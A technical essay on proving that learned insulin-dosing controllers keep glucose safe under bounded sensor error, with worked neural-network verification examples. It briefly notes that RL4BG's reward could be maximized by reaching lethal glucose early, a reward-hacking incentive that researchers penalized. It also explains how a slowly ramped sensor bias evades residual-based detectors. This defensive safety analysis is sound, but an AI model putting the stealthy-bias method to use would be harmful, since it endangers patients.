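# Certifying learned insulin controllers against bounded glucose sensor error

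## How insulin controllers work and what a safety certificate would claim

An automated insulin delivery (AID) system repeatedly measures a person's glucose with a sensor, uses a control algorithm to choose an insulin dose, and delivers it through a pump, with little or no human input. Older papers call it an "artificial pancreas". Researchers and manufacturers now test neural networks as all or part of the control algorithm, but nobody can tell by reading a network's weights how it will respond to a wrong sensor reading. A safety certificate for such a controller would be a mathematical proof that the patient's glucose stays within a safe range as long as the sensor's error stays within a stated bound.

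Developers first built these systems for type 1 diabetes, a chronic disease in which the body cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high (hyperglycemia), which damages health over years, and too much drives it below 70 mg/dL (hypoglycemia), which can cause coma or death. Without automation, patients have to count carbohydrates and work out their own doses several times a day.

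### The loop, and why a wrong dose is hard to undo

The sensor, a continuous glucose monitor, sits under the skin and reports a glucose value every five minutes. Its readings lag behind blood glucose because it samples the fluid between cells. Bequette, Cameron and colleagues (2016), in *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, put the lag at 5 to 10 minutes, with filtering and similar processing adding about as much again. The algorithm compares each reading with a target, computes a dose and sends it to the pump, which infuses the insulin under the skin. The pump delivers a slow background supply (basal insulin) and larger single doses (boluses) that cover a meal or correct a high reading. The calculation repeats with each new reading. Meals, exercise and stress also change glucose between readings, and the sensor detects them only through their effect on glucose.

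Even rapid-acting insulin has its peak effect around 75 minutes after delivery, according to Bequette and colleagues, and it keeps working for hours. A pump can deliver insulin or withhold it, but it cannot remove what it has already delivered. The same paper gives a typical basal rate as 1 unit per hour and the dose for a large meal as 15 units. Suppose a controller mistakes a sensor fault for a large meal and delivers those 15 units. Stopping the pump withholds only 1 unit per hour, so it would take 15 hours to offset the mistake, while the effect of the excess insulin peaks in a little over an hour. In practice, the patient has to eat sugar to counter the overdose, which they can do only if they are awake.

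Withholding insulin may do little to prevent low glucose. *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*, a July 2026 simulation study by Lops, Ramdan and colleagues, used a safety layer that cut insulin to zero whenever the reading fell below 90 mg/dL. Under one of the study's learned controllers, a virtual adult still spent 20.7% of the time below 70 mg/dL, presumably because of insulin already under the skin.

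The direction of a sensor error therefore matters. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) points out that readings far above true glucose raise the risk of hypoglycemia, and readings below it raise the risk of hyperglycemia. Hypoglycemia can kill quickly, and most of the proofs and attacks in this field are about it.

### Standard controllers

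Most insulin controllers use one of two algorithms. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds up three terms, based on the current gap between reading and target, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. It is simple and works well in practice, but it can only react, so it tends to respond late to meals. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a patient model, a set of equations for how glucose responds to insulin and food. At each step it forecasts glucose for many candidate dose sequences, picks the sequence whose forecast scores best, delivers only the first dose, and repeats the process at the next reading. Medtronic's early commercial system used PID. Lops and colleagues classify its successor, the MiniMed 780G, as MPC, along with Tandem's Control-IQ. Engineers argued for years over which algorithm was better for insulin delivery, and Bequette and colleagues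 cite a head-to-head clinical trial that favored MPC.

### Three ways to put a network in the loop

A network can replace the whole algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a training program lets a controller act in a simulator, scores the results, and adjusts the controller toward higher scores. The result is a policy, a function that maps recent readings and doses to the next dose. The best-known insulin example is RL4BG, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained it on virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for testing. RL4BG takes four hours of history (48 readings and 48 doses) and outputs one dose. The patient does not announce meals.

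Fox and colleagues scaled RL4BG's output so that the largest possible dose in a five-minute step is about a normal meal bolus. The network can therefore deliver a meal's worth of insulin based on the readings alone. Its score was the negative of a clinical risk function that assigns the same risk to 70 and 280 mg/dL. Because that score is never positive and the simulation ended when glucose reached lethal levels, a policy could maximize its total by reaching those levels early. The researchers added a penalty of 100,000 points to remove this incentive. During training the policy draws its doses at random from a distribution, but in testing the researchers used the mean dose, which makes the tested controller a fixed function of 96 numbers that a verifier can analyze.

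RL4BG did very well in simulation. Over more than 2.1 million simulated hours and 30 virtual patients, it cut median glycemic risk from 8.34 to 4.24 against the baseline algorithms, and total time in hypoglycemia from 4,610 days to 6. Those six days arose under ordinary simulated sensor noise, which nobody had chosen to do harm. The result is an average over sampled days and gives no limit on what the worst allowed sequence of readings could do. (Attacks on RL4BG have since looked for such sequences.)

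In the second design, the network forecasts glucose, and a separate optimizer tests candidate doses against the forecast and picks the best one. This is much like MPC, but with a learned model in place of the equations. A wrong sensor reading distorts the forecast, which shifts the optimizer's choice. Bounding the forecast error is not enough to bound the change in dose, because two very different doses can have nearly equal scores, and a small forecast error can then change which one the optimizer picks.

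A network can also imitate an existing controller, usually because MPC needs more memory and computation than a pump can spare. AIDANET, from the University of Virginia, is the leading example. Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, tested a version of it for a week in six adults. A later review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, reports that the network took up 11 Kb, compared with about 3,500 Kb for the earlier version. It also reports a retrospective comparison in which 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, and none deviated when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

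That agreement is close, but the tolerance is large relative to a basal dose. At an ordinary basal rate of 1 unit per hour, a five-minute dose is about 0.083 units, and the tolerance is more than a third of that. If the network doses every five minutes, the remaining 1% amounts to about three doses a day that fall outside the tolerance by an unstated amount. More important for a certificate, the comparison covers only the glucose histories in the data. A faulty sensor produces other histories, and on those the network may dose differently from the controller it copies. A proof about the original MPC would apply to the network only with a proved limit on the difference between their doses.

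### What patients use in late 2026

According to a 2024 paper on GlucOS, a research system that places a small checked program around an unverified one, no AID system used deep networks. This may still be true of products on sale. Tandem's newest pump, a tubeless version of the Mobi that the FDA cleared on November 12, 2026, keeps the company's Control-IQ+ algorithm (secwatch.observer, *Tandem wins FDA 510(k) clearance for tubeless Tandem Mobi insulin pump*, 2026), which Tandem Diabetes Care (2026) describes as "advanced hybrid closed-loop technology". The MiniMed Flex, cleared in March, runs what MiniMed (2026) calls the "SmartGuard adaptive algorithm". Neither description mentions a neural network, but these are marketing phrases, and makers publish too little about how their algorithms work to rule one out.

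A hybrid system adjusts insulin by itself between meals but still depends on the patient at mealtimes. Most systems require people to count carbohydrates and take a dose before eating, MedTech Dive reports. A fully closed loop would remove this requirement, and several companies are close to having one. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reviewed a first trial of MiniMed's next algorithm, Vivera, in 24 adults. Time in range (the share of time between 70 and 180 mg/dL) was 82.3% when participants announced every meal and 73.8% when they announced none. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed at 0.2 to 0.3% throughout. Participants' diabetes was already tightly controlled, so these results may not apply to other people. MiniMed has since started a US pivotal study, the large trial that supports an application to the regulator.

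Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, is running a pivotal trial of its own fully closed-loop system in up to 350 adults with type 2 diabetes, according to Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D*. Insulet plans to apply to the FDA in 2027 and launch in 2028. Its chief medical officer told Hospital Management that the algorithm was "trained on extensive real and simulated patient data", which suggests machine learning but doesn't specify what kind.

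So the GlucOS statement no longer holds for systems in clinical trials, and it was already becoming outdated the year it was published. In May 2024, the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* reported a trial of what its team called a "Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas". AIDANET has since entered a 40-person home trial with Tandem as a collaborating sponsor. DecenTrialz's *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET, an Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm* lists the trial as recruiting. Tandem also has a separate fully closed-loop system, Freedom, and has not publicly tied its product plans to AIDANET. In October 2026, Isaacs mentioned neural-network systems in phase 3 trials in *Diabetes Dialogue* but did not name them.

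In a hybrid system, a large dose usually requires someone to announce a meal. A fully closed-loop system has no meal announcement, so the algorithm infers meals from rising glucose readings, and a sensor error that looks like a meal can also trigger a large dose.

### Proofs and attack tests

Verification means proving that a system meets a written property for every input in a stated set. For example, a proof might show that a pump's program never commands more than 2 units at once for any reading between 40 and 400 mg/dL. Robustness certification verifies a narrower property, that the output stays acceptable when the input moves a bounded distance from a given value. If the true glucose is 150 mg/dL and the sensor may be off by 15, a robustness certificate might establish that the dose stays under 0.5 units for every reading from 135 to 165. An attack test searches the same interval for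 a reading that pushes the dose to 0.5 units or more. Finding one disproves the claim and gives a concrete failure to study. Finding none doesn't prove the claim, because the search may have missed a failure.

A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, provided its model and assumptions hold. It is unsound to test a thousand readings between 135 and 165 and declare the controller safe if they all pass, because a reading between two of the tested ones could still fail. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof of safety or a counterexample. For a controller that takes one whole-number reading between 40 and 400, checking all 361 values is both sound and complete.

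Checking every possible input is infeasible when a controller uses a history of readings. RL4BG takes 48 readings. If each can be off by up to 10 mg/dL in whole numbers, each has 21 possible values, and a single dosing decision has 21^48 possible inputs, or about 10^63. Practical methods therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible behavior and perhaps some impossible ones. Suppose the network's actual doses under the allowed errors range from 0.2 to 0.4 units, and the method computes a range of 0.1 to 0.6. This proves that the doses stay below a safety limit of 0.7. The proof would fail for a limit of 0.5, even though the network is safe, and the computed range alone would not show whether the failure was a false alarm or a real danger. Such methods are sound, because they never certify an unsafe network, but incomplete, because they cannot certify every safe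 one. Much of the technical work in this field aims to tighten these ranges while keeping the computation practical.

A safety certificate is separate from regulatory clearance, and a system can have either without the other. When the FDA clears a pump or an algorithm, it judges a product for an intended use, largely on clinical and procedural evidence. For one Control-IQ+ clearance, which covers use in pregnancy, Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* lists a randomized trial in 91 women and compliance with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The mathematical proof behind a certificate covers the algorithm and a model of the patient, but not the physical device. Insulet recalled certain lots of Omnipod 5 pods in March 2026 after 18 reports of serious adverse events, according to Hospital Management, and a proof about the dosing algorithm would not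 have caught the defect in those pods.

### The question a certificate has to answer

Write G(t) for true glucose at step t and e(t) for the sensor error, so that the reading is G(t) + e(t). The controller turns recent readings and doses into the next dose. The patient model, with parameters p for one particular patient, turns that dose and any food into the next value of glucose, and the loop goes round. Let E be the error set (every sequence of errors the claim covers), P the set of patients, T the last step of the time horizon and S the range of safe glucose values. The claim is then:

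for every p in P, every e in E and every t from 0 to T, G(t) is in S.

In words: for every error sequence in the set, every patient in the model and every time in the horizon, does glucose stay safe?

The claim covers whole sequences of readings because the effects of errors accumulate. One reading that is 30 mg/dL too high may add a fraction of a unit of insulin, but the same error held for three hours affects 36 consecutive doses, and each dose changes the glucose measured at the next reading. A certificate for a single decision of the network, however tight, does not bound this cumulative effect.

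A certificate must also specify carefully which patients it covers. Fox and colleagues tested on 30 virtual patients, and a proof could cover exactly those 30 or a continuous range of parameters around them. Bequette and colleagues found the FDA-accepted simulator of little use for tuning their controller, because regulators had accepted it only at the population level and the researchers were interested in the extreme patients in whom the controller failed. A proof over P applies to a real patient only to the extent that P includes a virtual patient who responds the same way.

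The horizon has to be long enough for the insulin to act. A proof that covered only the first thirty minutes after a wrong dose would stop well before that dose had its peak effect.

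## Stating the safety property and the sensor error bound

For low glucose, the safe range reduces to a floor, and the claim becomes:

for every p in P, every e in E and every t from 0 to T, G(t) ≥ 70 mg/dL.

A controller can keep every reading above 70 mg/dL while the patient's true glucose is 50, so proving the same formula for readings would not show that the patient is safe. With five-minute steps, T = 96 covers eight hours. The claim also needs limits on food and a set of starting states, because no controller can protect a patient who starts at 72 mg/dL with five units of insulin still to act. The hard case is usually a small or missed meal for a glucose floor and a large meal for a ceiling.

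Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, prove a claim with nearly all of these parts for a controller made of formulas instead of a network. The controller keeps true glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL at all times, and the infusion rate between zero and the pump's maximum, for every patient whose parameters lie in stated intervals and every unannounced meal whose effect is within a stated size. The proof does not cover errors in the glucose reading. An estimator computes glucose and two insulin quantities from the readings, and the paper takes three standard deviations as the limit on each estimate's error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them exceed that limit, which is nearly one a day at five-minute intervals. The theorem's conditions include the limits for the two insulin quantities but omit the one for glucose, and the dosing formula uses true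 glucose, which no real controller has.

It also holds only for its patient model, which has three equations. When the researchers ran the same controller on a more detailed simulator with 13 state variables, six virtual patients eating three meals a day spent an average of 6.6% of the time above 180 mg/dL, though none went below 70.

### Weaker properties

A limit on doses can be proved without the patient model that a proof about true glucose needs, but how much it protects the patient depends entirely on the limit chosen. For a policy π that receives recent readings and doses y, the property is π(y) ≤ u_max for every y that the allowed errors can produce. RL4BG's cap of about a meal bolus per step holds by construction but prevents very little. Even a cap of 0.25 units per step allows 3 units an hour, three times a typical basal rate.

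One can instead limit how much a sensor error e changes the dose: |π(y + e) − π(y)| ≤ δ. Most neural network verifiers handle this robustness property, but it does not ensure that π(y) is a sensible dose. A broken controller that delivers 5 units at every step satisfies it with δ = 0.

Rules about doses in context are more informative. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how signals behave over time. Each rule has the form "throughout the run, whenever these conditions hold, the controller does not take this action". One might forbid raising the insulin rate while glucose is below target and falling. They learn the thresholds from simulated faults and assume that the sensor data are fault-free. If the readings are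 wrong, a controller can appear to obey every rule while breaking one at the patient's actual glucose level.

A limit on time below range applies to true glucose and requires, for example, that G(t) be below 70 mg/dL in no more than 4% of steps. That allows about 58 minutes a day below 70 mg/dL and doesn't limit how low glucose goes in that time. Such percentages work well for comparing treatments, which is how clinicians use them. For a certificate, it would make sense to pair one with a lower value that glucose must never fall below, such as 54 mg/dL.

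Dose limits are still worth proving, since a proof about the patient can use them as inputs. They just can't replace it.

### How real sensors err

Vettoretti, Battocchio and colleagues (2019), in *Development of an Error Model for a Factory-Calibrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensor*, fitted a model to 79 ten-day recordings from the Dexcom G6, using laboratory blood measurements as the reference. In the model,

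reading = gain × delayed glucose + offset + noise.

The G6's delay has a median time constant of 3.8 minutes, compared with 9.7 minutes for an older Dexcom sensor. *Modeling the Error of the Medtronic Paradigm Veo Enlite Glucose Sensor* reports a mean of 9.4 minutes for the Enlite. When glucose changes at a steady rate, the error is roughly the rate times the delay. If glucose falls by 2 mg/dL per minute, the G6 reads about 8 mg/dL too high and the Enlite about 19, and errors in this direction are dangerous when glucose is dropping.

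Gain and offset describe calibration error. The median gain is 0.95 and the median offset is 6.35 mg/dL, so a true 70 reads as 73 and a true 200 as 196. But a quarter of the sensors had a gain above 1.03, and a quarter had an offset above 10.5 mg/dL. A sensor with a gain of 1.03 and an offset of 10.5 would read 13.5 mg/dL too high at a true 100. The gain also drifts over the ten days, and the researchers needed a quadratic in time to describe it. *Continuous glucose monitoring in neonates* points out that drift can produce a steady reading while blood glucose is falling.

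The noise term v has a memory of two readings:

v(t) = 1.30 v(t−1) − 0.42 v(t−2) + w(t),

where w is fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 3.19 mg/dL. These median values imply a standard deviation of about 8.7 mg/dL for v itself and a correlation of 0.92 between one reading's noise and the next. If one reading is 15 too high, the next probably is too. The model is good for generating realistic readings in a simulator, but it contains no largest error, because nothing caps w.

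It also leaves out pressure on the sensor and lost signals. Lying on a sensor can lower its readings for 15 to 30 minutes, mostly at night, according to Blauw and colleagues. The low readings only make a controller withhold insulin, but the recovery may be worse because a quick rise in readings can look like a meal. A dropout produces no reading, so there is no error to bound. A certificate has to specify what the controller receives instead, such as the last value or a signal to fall back on a preset basal rate. Blauw and colleagues recommend the fallback once readings have been missing for more than 10 to 20 minutes.

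Accuracy also varies with glucose and with the sensor's age. For two FreeStyle Libre models, *Accuracy and Reliability of Intermittent Scanning and Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems* reports an average error of 13.9% below 70 mg/dL (from only 65 measurements) and 7.7% above 250 mg/dL. The average error was 13.6% on the first day and 10.4% afterwards. Some errors have no known cause. In *Measurement delay associated with the Guardian® RT continuous glucose monitoring system*, the errors left after fitting a model were sometimes consistently positive or negative for one person. *Discrepancies between current displayed and auto‐logged glucose values in FreeStyle Libre 3* (Witthauer, Mendez and colleagues, 2025) describes differences between the value on the screen and the value in the log, so an error bound taken from logged data may not apply to the values a controller uses.

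Sensor errors can also be deliberate. *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Niu and Lam, 2025) lists injected bias and false data alongside accidental faults. A worst-case proof covers every error sequence in E, whatever its cause.

### What the US accuracy rule requires

An integrated sensor is one that the FDA allows to feed other devices, including insulin dosing systems. The accuracy criteria are in 21 CFR 862.1355, which the agency published as FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). A manufacturer compares readings with laboratory blood measurements in a clinical study. For adults, the shares of readings must exceed these values, with 95% confidence:

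| Sensor reading | Distance from blood glucose | Share of readings within it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | ±15 mg/dL | 85% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | ±40 mg/dL | 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | ±15% | 70% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | ±40% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | ±15% | 80% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | ±40% | 99% |
| Whole range | ±20% | 87% |

The ±40% rows limit how often a reading can be off by more than 40%, but not how far off it can be, so they don't bound the error. A sensor takes 288 readings a day, so if 99% of them fall within ±40%, about three do not. If misses were independent, only about 6% of days would have none, and a proof that assumes every reading is within ±40% would apply only to those days.

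Misses are not independent, because sensor noise is strongly persistent. They come in runs, which leaves more days free of misses but makes long periods of error more likely. Over a ten-day sensor life, 1% of readings is about 29, or nearly two and a half hours if they are consecutive. The misses could also belong to a few bad sensors. A product in which one sensor in 200 was always outside the band, and the rest never were, could meet the 99% criteria in a large enough study.

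Two criteria are absolute. No reading below 70 mg/dL may correspond to blood glucose above 180, and no reading above 180 may correspond to blood glucose below 70. These criteria apply only to the pairs measured in the study. Even if they held everywhere, they would be too loose for a proof, because they allow a reading of 175 when blood glucose is 45, or 300 when it is 75. The rule also forbids clinically significant gaps in the data and allows at most 1% of readings to show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute while it is really falling by more than 2. This limit on false trends matters for any controller that infers meals, but because it is a percentage, it still allows some false trends.

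Newer sensors still produce some readings with large errors. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Prospective Multicenter Assessment of the Accuracy and Safety*, tested the Yuwell CT3 sensor in 71 adults and found 98.2% of values within 30 mg/dL or 30% of the reference. That is a good result, but it leaves about five readings a day outside those limits.

### Choosing an error set

The simplest error set limits the error in every reading to a constant b, so |e(t)| ≤ b for all t. Verifiers handle this set easily because the error in each reading varies independently within its own interval. With b = 20, the set contains a constant error of +20, which real sensors do produce. It also contains an error that alternates between +20 and −20 every five minutes, which real sensors hardly ever produce. A controller that reacts to the rate of change might fail on the alternating error, and the proof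 would then fail because of a very rare fault.

A percentage limit, |e(t)| ≤ q·G(t), is closer to how manufacturers report accuracy. At q = 20%, it allows an error of 14 mg/dL when true glucose is 70 mg/dL and 50 mg/dL when it is 250. But relative accuracy is worst at low glucose, where the limit is tightest in mg/dL. The FDA criteria switch to fixed amounts below 70 mg/dL, and an error set can also use a fixed amount at low glucose by taking the larger of 15 mg/dL and 15%. The base of the percentage also matters. The FDA uses blood glucose as the base, so a reading of 98 mg/dL at a true 70 has a 40% error, but the same difference is only 29% of the reading.

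To exclude implausible jumps, one can limit the change in error between readings: |e(t) − e(t−1)| ≤ c. In the G6 model, the change in noise between readings has a standard deviation of about 3.6 mg/dL, so c = 10 would cover most ordinary steps. Even with c = 2, the error can still reach 40 mg/dL in 100 minutes, so long horizons also require a fixed limit on the size of the error. The limit on changes also excludes the sudden errors that occur when pressure on the sensor begins or ends.

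A total budget limits the sum of |e(t)| over the horizon. A budget of 240 mg/dL allows an error of 40 mg/dL for six readings, or half an hour, which suits brief faults such as pressure on the sensor. It is a poor fit for calibration error, because a sensor that reads 10 mg/dL too high all day accumulates 2,880 mg/dL of error.

### Errors small enough to escape a detector

Another approach is to define E as the set of all error sequences that do not raise an alarm in an anomaly detector, which avoids having to guess a number in mg/dL. Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor*, built such a detector for an insulin loop. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements, predicts each reading from a patient model, the doses and the earlier readings. The difference between reading and prediction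 is the residual. The detector divides the squared residual by the residual's normal variance and raises an alarm above 3.841, which corresponds to a residual of 1.96 standard deviations and a false alarm rate of 5%. That would be 14 false alarms a day, so a product would need a higher threshold, which would let larger errors through.

A small residual does not imply a small error, because the prediction comes from earlier readings that may also be wrong. Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback–Leibler divergence*, give the general formula for the residual that a constant bias leaves. Take the simplest case, a system with one state that shrinks by a factor A at each step and a filter with gain L. A bias b appears in full in the first residual, but in the long run the residual settles at

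b × (1 − L/(1 − A + L)).

With A = 0.98 and L = 0.3, a bias of 40 mg/dL settles at a residual of 2.5. If the residual's standard deviation is normally 3, the alarm rate rises only from 5% to about 13%. Dong and Teixeira measure how detectable a bias is by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much two probability distributions differ. Here it falls from 89 at the start to 0.35. An attacker therefore does best to add the bias slowly and avoid the initial jump, and slow sensor drift avoids that jump even without an attacker.

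Tosun and colleagues simulated this with a PID controller targeting 100 mg/dL and a bias that rose gradually toward +40 mg/dL, starting at the moment of a 75-gram meal. True glucose became dangerously low while the readings stayed near the target. The detector raises its threshold after a meal to avoid alarms from a wrong carbohydrate estimate, then uses seven readings to correct the estimate and returns to the normal threshold. It caught the attack soon after that return. Based on the filter they used, the bias would have reached only about 5 mg/dL after an hour. A small enough bias can still go undetected during the half hour when the threshold is raised. The simulation used one virtual patient whose parameters the detector knew, and a real patient would be harder to predict.

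*KnowSafe* (2023) reports a milder result, in which small biases that its detector missed did not change the doses enough to cause unsafe states. That detector accumulates residuals over time instead of judging each alone, and *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) notes that detectors with this kind of memory have an advantage against small, persistent errors. The two insulin studies also used different controllers and attacks, so their results don't conflict. They do suggest that a detector-limited error set means little until one specifies the detector, its threshold and its patient model. The proof then has to include all three in the loop, along with the system's response to an alarm and the insulin delivered before the alarm.

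### The limit under a constant error

One limit holds for networks and formulas alike. Suppose the sensor error is a constant b and the controller succeeds in holding the readings at its target r. Each reading is G + b, so

G + b = r, and therefore G = r − b.

With a target of 110 mg/dL, a sensor error of +40 keeps the patient's glucose at 70. *Outcomes of Diabetes Management with Continuous Glucose Monitoring Technology* reports that some MiniMed 780G users choose a target of 100. At that target, an error of +30 is enough to keep glucose at 70. In the simulation by Tosun and colleagues, a target of 100 and an error of +40 would lead to 60. Better control does not help, because a controller that holds its readings closer to the target r also holds the patient's glucose closer to r − b.

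A controller that responds less strongly to its readings is less affected by sensor error, but it also corrects less of a real disturbance. For a linear controller at steady state, the share of a persistent sensor bias that ends up in true glucose equals the share of a persistent disturbance that the controller removes. If it corrects 90% of a persistent rise in glucose, it also turns 90% of a persistent sensor error into a real change in glucose. For controllers with an integral term, such as PID, both shares are 100% as long as the pump stays within its limits.

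A controller may be unable to detect a sensor error from its own doses. In the patient model that Tosun and colleagues use, with their parameter values, holding true glucose at 110 takes 1.47 units of insulin an hour and holding it at 70 takes 2.50. If the sensor reads 110 when true glucose is 70, a controller with an exact model of this patient could detect that the dose is too high for the reading. But a patient who is 1.7 times less sensitive to insulin needs the same 2.50 units to stay at a true 110, so with a perfect sensor that patient produces identical readings and doses at steady state. Singh and colleagues tested their controller on virtual patients whose sensitivity differed by a factor of three, and sensitivity also changes within one person over a day. If P contains both patients, only their responses to changes or a second measurement, such as a fingerstick, could tell them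 apart.

This gives a quick check on any proposed claim. For a controller that holds readings at r, a floor of 70 over a long horizon requires b ≤ r − 70. This condition is necessary but far from sufficient, since glucose will dip below its steady level after meals and corrections, and errors can compound through the loop. With a bound of +40 and a target of 100, no such controller will pass, so a failed proof is no evidence against the network. A successful proof would be suspect, because it might rest on a horizon too short for glucose to settle or a patient set too narrow to reveal the error.

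The limit also depends heavily on the form of the error set. With a target of 100, a constant error of +40% leaves the patient at 71, just above the floor, while a constant error of +40 mg/dL leaves them at 60. The bound can also be asymmetric. With a target of 110, errors down to −70 keep the steady level at or below 180, so under this limit a claim that covers both ends of the range could allow errors from −70 to +40 at most.

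How long an error lasts matters as much as its size. Blauw and colleagues point out that fingerstick checks may come only every 12 hours, or even every 48, so a certificate should cover a bias that lasts at least that long. A reasonable bound would combine a modest lasting error, perhaps 20 mg/dL, with a larger one for up to half an hour. Choosing the numbers requires sensor data, and the most useful figure would be the share of sensors whose error stays within the bound for their whole lifetime. If that share were 95%, the proof would guarantee nothing for one sensor in 20. The FDA criteria don't require manufacturers to report this share.

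## Bounding the dose a network can give when its readings are wrong

Before modeling the patient, one can ask what the smallest and largest doses are that the network can output for a given glucose history and bound on sensor error.

A policy with two inputs is enough to show how the main methods work. Let x1 be the latest reading and x2 the previous one, both in tens of mg/dL above 120, and let the dose in units of insulin be

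u = ReLU(x1 − 1) − 0.5·ReLU(x1 − x2).

ReLU(z), the rectified linear unit, is the larger of z and 0. Most networks that verifiers handle are built from it. The first term gives insulin for readings above 130 mg/dL, and the second subtracts some when the reading has just jumped, as it might after a sensor fault. Suppose an accurate sensor would read 150 mg/dL now and would have read 140 five minutes ago. Then x1 = 3, x2 = 2 and the dose is 1.5 units. If each reading can be off by up to 10 mg/dL, x1 can be anything from 2 to 4 and x2 anything from 1 to 3. The true range of doses is 0.5 to 2.5 units.

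### Interval propagation

The simplest method computes the range of each operation's output in the network from the ranges of its inputs. Here x1 − 1 lies between 1 and 3, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference x1 − x2 lies between 2 − 3 = −1 and 4 − 1 = 3, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 3. The dose is therefore between 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and 3 − 0 = 3.

For a whole layer z = Wx + b, if each input is within r of a center c, the output ranges have center Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Bounding the whole network this way takes about as much computation as running it twice.

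The range is sound but too wide, because the method ignores that x1 is the same number in both terms. A dose of −0.5 would need x1 = 2 in the first term and x1 = 4 in the second. Each layer of a network can widen the range further in this way, and in a deep network the final range is often too wide to be useful.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. The neuron ReLU(x1 − 1) is easy, because its input is always positive here and it simply equals x1 − 1. The other neuron's input can have either sign. If the input z ranges from l below zero to h above it, two straight lines enclose the bent graph of the ReLU:

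αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

With l = −1 and h = 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1). CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related algorithms, set α to 1 when h is larger than −l, as it is here, and to 0 otherwise.

The second neuron lowers the dose, so the largest dose uses its lower line:

u ≤ (x1 − 1) − 0.5(x1 − x2) = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1 ≤ 2.5.

The smallest dose uses its upper line:

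u ≥ (x1 − 1) − 0.375(x1 − x2 + 1) = 0.625·x1 + 0.375·x2 − 1.375 ≥ 0.25.

The range is now 0.25 to 2.5 units. The two occurrences of x1 have partly cancelled, which interval propagation does not allow. If the safety limit were 2.6 units, this method would prove that the dose stays within it, while interval propagation would not. Neither method could prove that the dose stays above 0.4 units, although it does.

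In a deeper network, the method substitutes such lines backwards from the output to the inputs and repeats this for each layer whose ranges it needs. The amount of computation grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, but it runs well on graphics processors. A refinement called α-CROWN also searches for the best slope α for each neuron. In the example, the upper bound is 3 − 0.5α, so α = 1 gives the tightest bound. Changing α does not improve the lower bound, which depends on the other line.

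### Mixed-integer programming

An exact method has to represent the bend in the ReLU. Mixed-integer programming does this with a variable a that can only be 0 or 1. For y = ReLU(z), with z between l and h, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When a = 0, the constraints force y to be 0 and z to be at most 0. When a = 1, they force y = z and z to be at least 0. This is called the "big-M" encoding, after the large constants M that replace h and −l when those values haven't been computed.

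The example needs only one such variable, for x1 − x2. With a = 1 the dose is 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1, which ranges from 0.5 to 2.5. With a = 0 the dose is x1 − 1, which ranges from 1 to 2 because x1 cannot exceed x2. The exact range over both cases is 0.5 to 2.5.

A solver avoids trying every combination by first letting a take fractional values and discarding cases that already fail. How well this works depends on the constants. With l = −1 and h = 3, the fractional problem gives a lower bound of 0.25, the same as linear relaxation. With a loose M of 1,000 in both places, the bound drops to about −249. The final answer would still be right, but such a loose bound would help the solver discard very few cases. Tools therefore compute tight ranges before using them to build the program.

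*Sherlock*, by Dutta, Kushner and colleagues, describes an older tool of the same name that saves work by combining this with ordinary search. The tool starts at some input and climbs until the output stops rising. An integer program then looks for an input that raises the output by at least a small tolerance. In the example, the tool might climb from 1.5 units to 2.5, find that no input reaches 2.51, and report 2.51 as the upper bound. If the integer program finds a higher point, the climb resumes from there.

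### SMT solving

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for values that meet a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. To verify a network, one gives the solver the allowed inputs and the negation of the desired property. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* that "SAT" means the solver found a violation, and "UNSAT" means that none exists and the property holds.

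For a limit of 2.6 units, the conditions are 2 ≤ x1 ≤ 4, 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3 and u > 2.6. If x1 ≥ x2, the last condition requires x1 + x2 > 7.2, but the sum is at most 7. If x1 < x2, it requires x1 > 3.6, but x1 must be below 3 because x2 is at most 3. Neither case has a solution, so the answer is UNSAT. For a limit of 2.4, the solver could return x1 = 4 and x2 = 3, which correspond to readings of 160 and 150.

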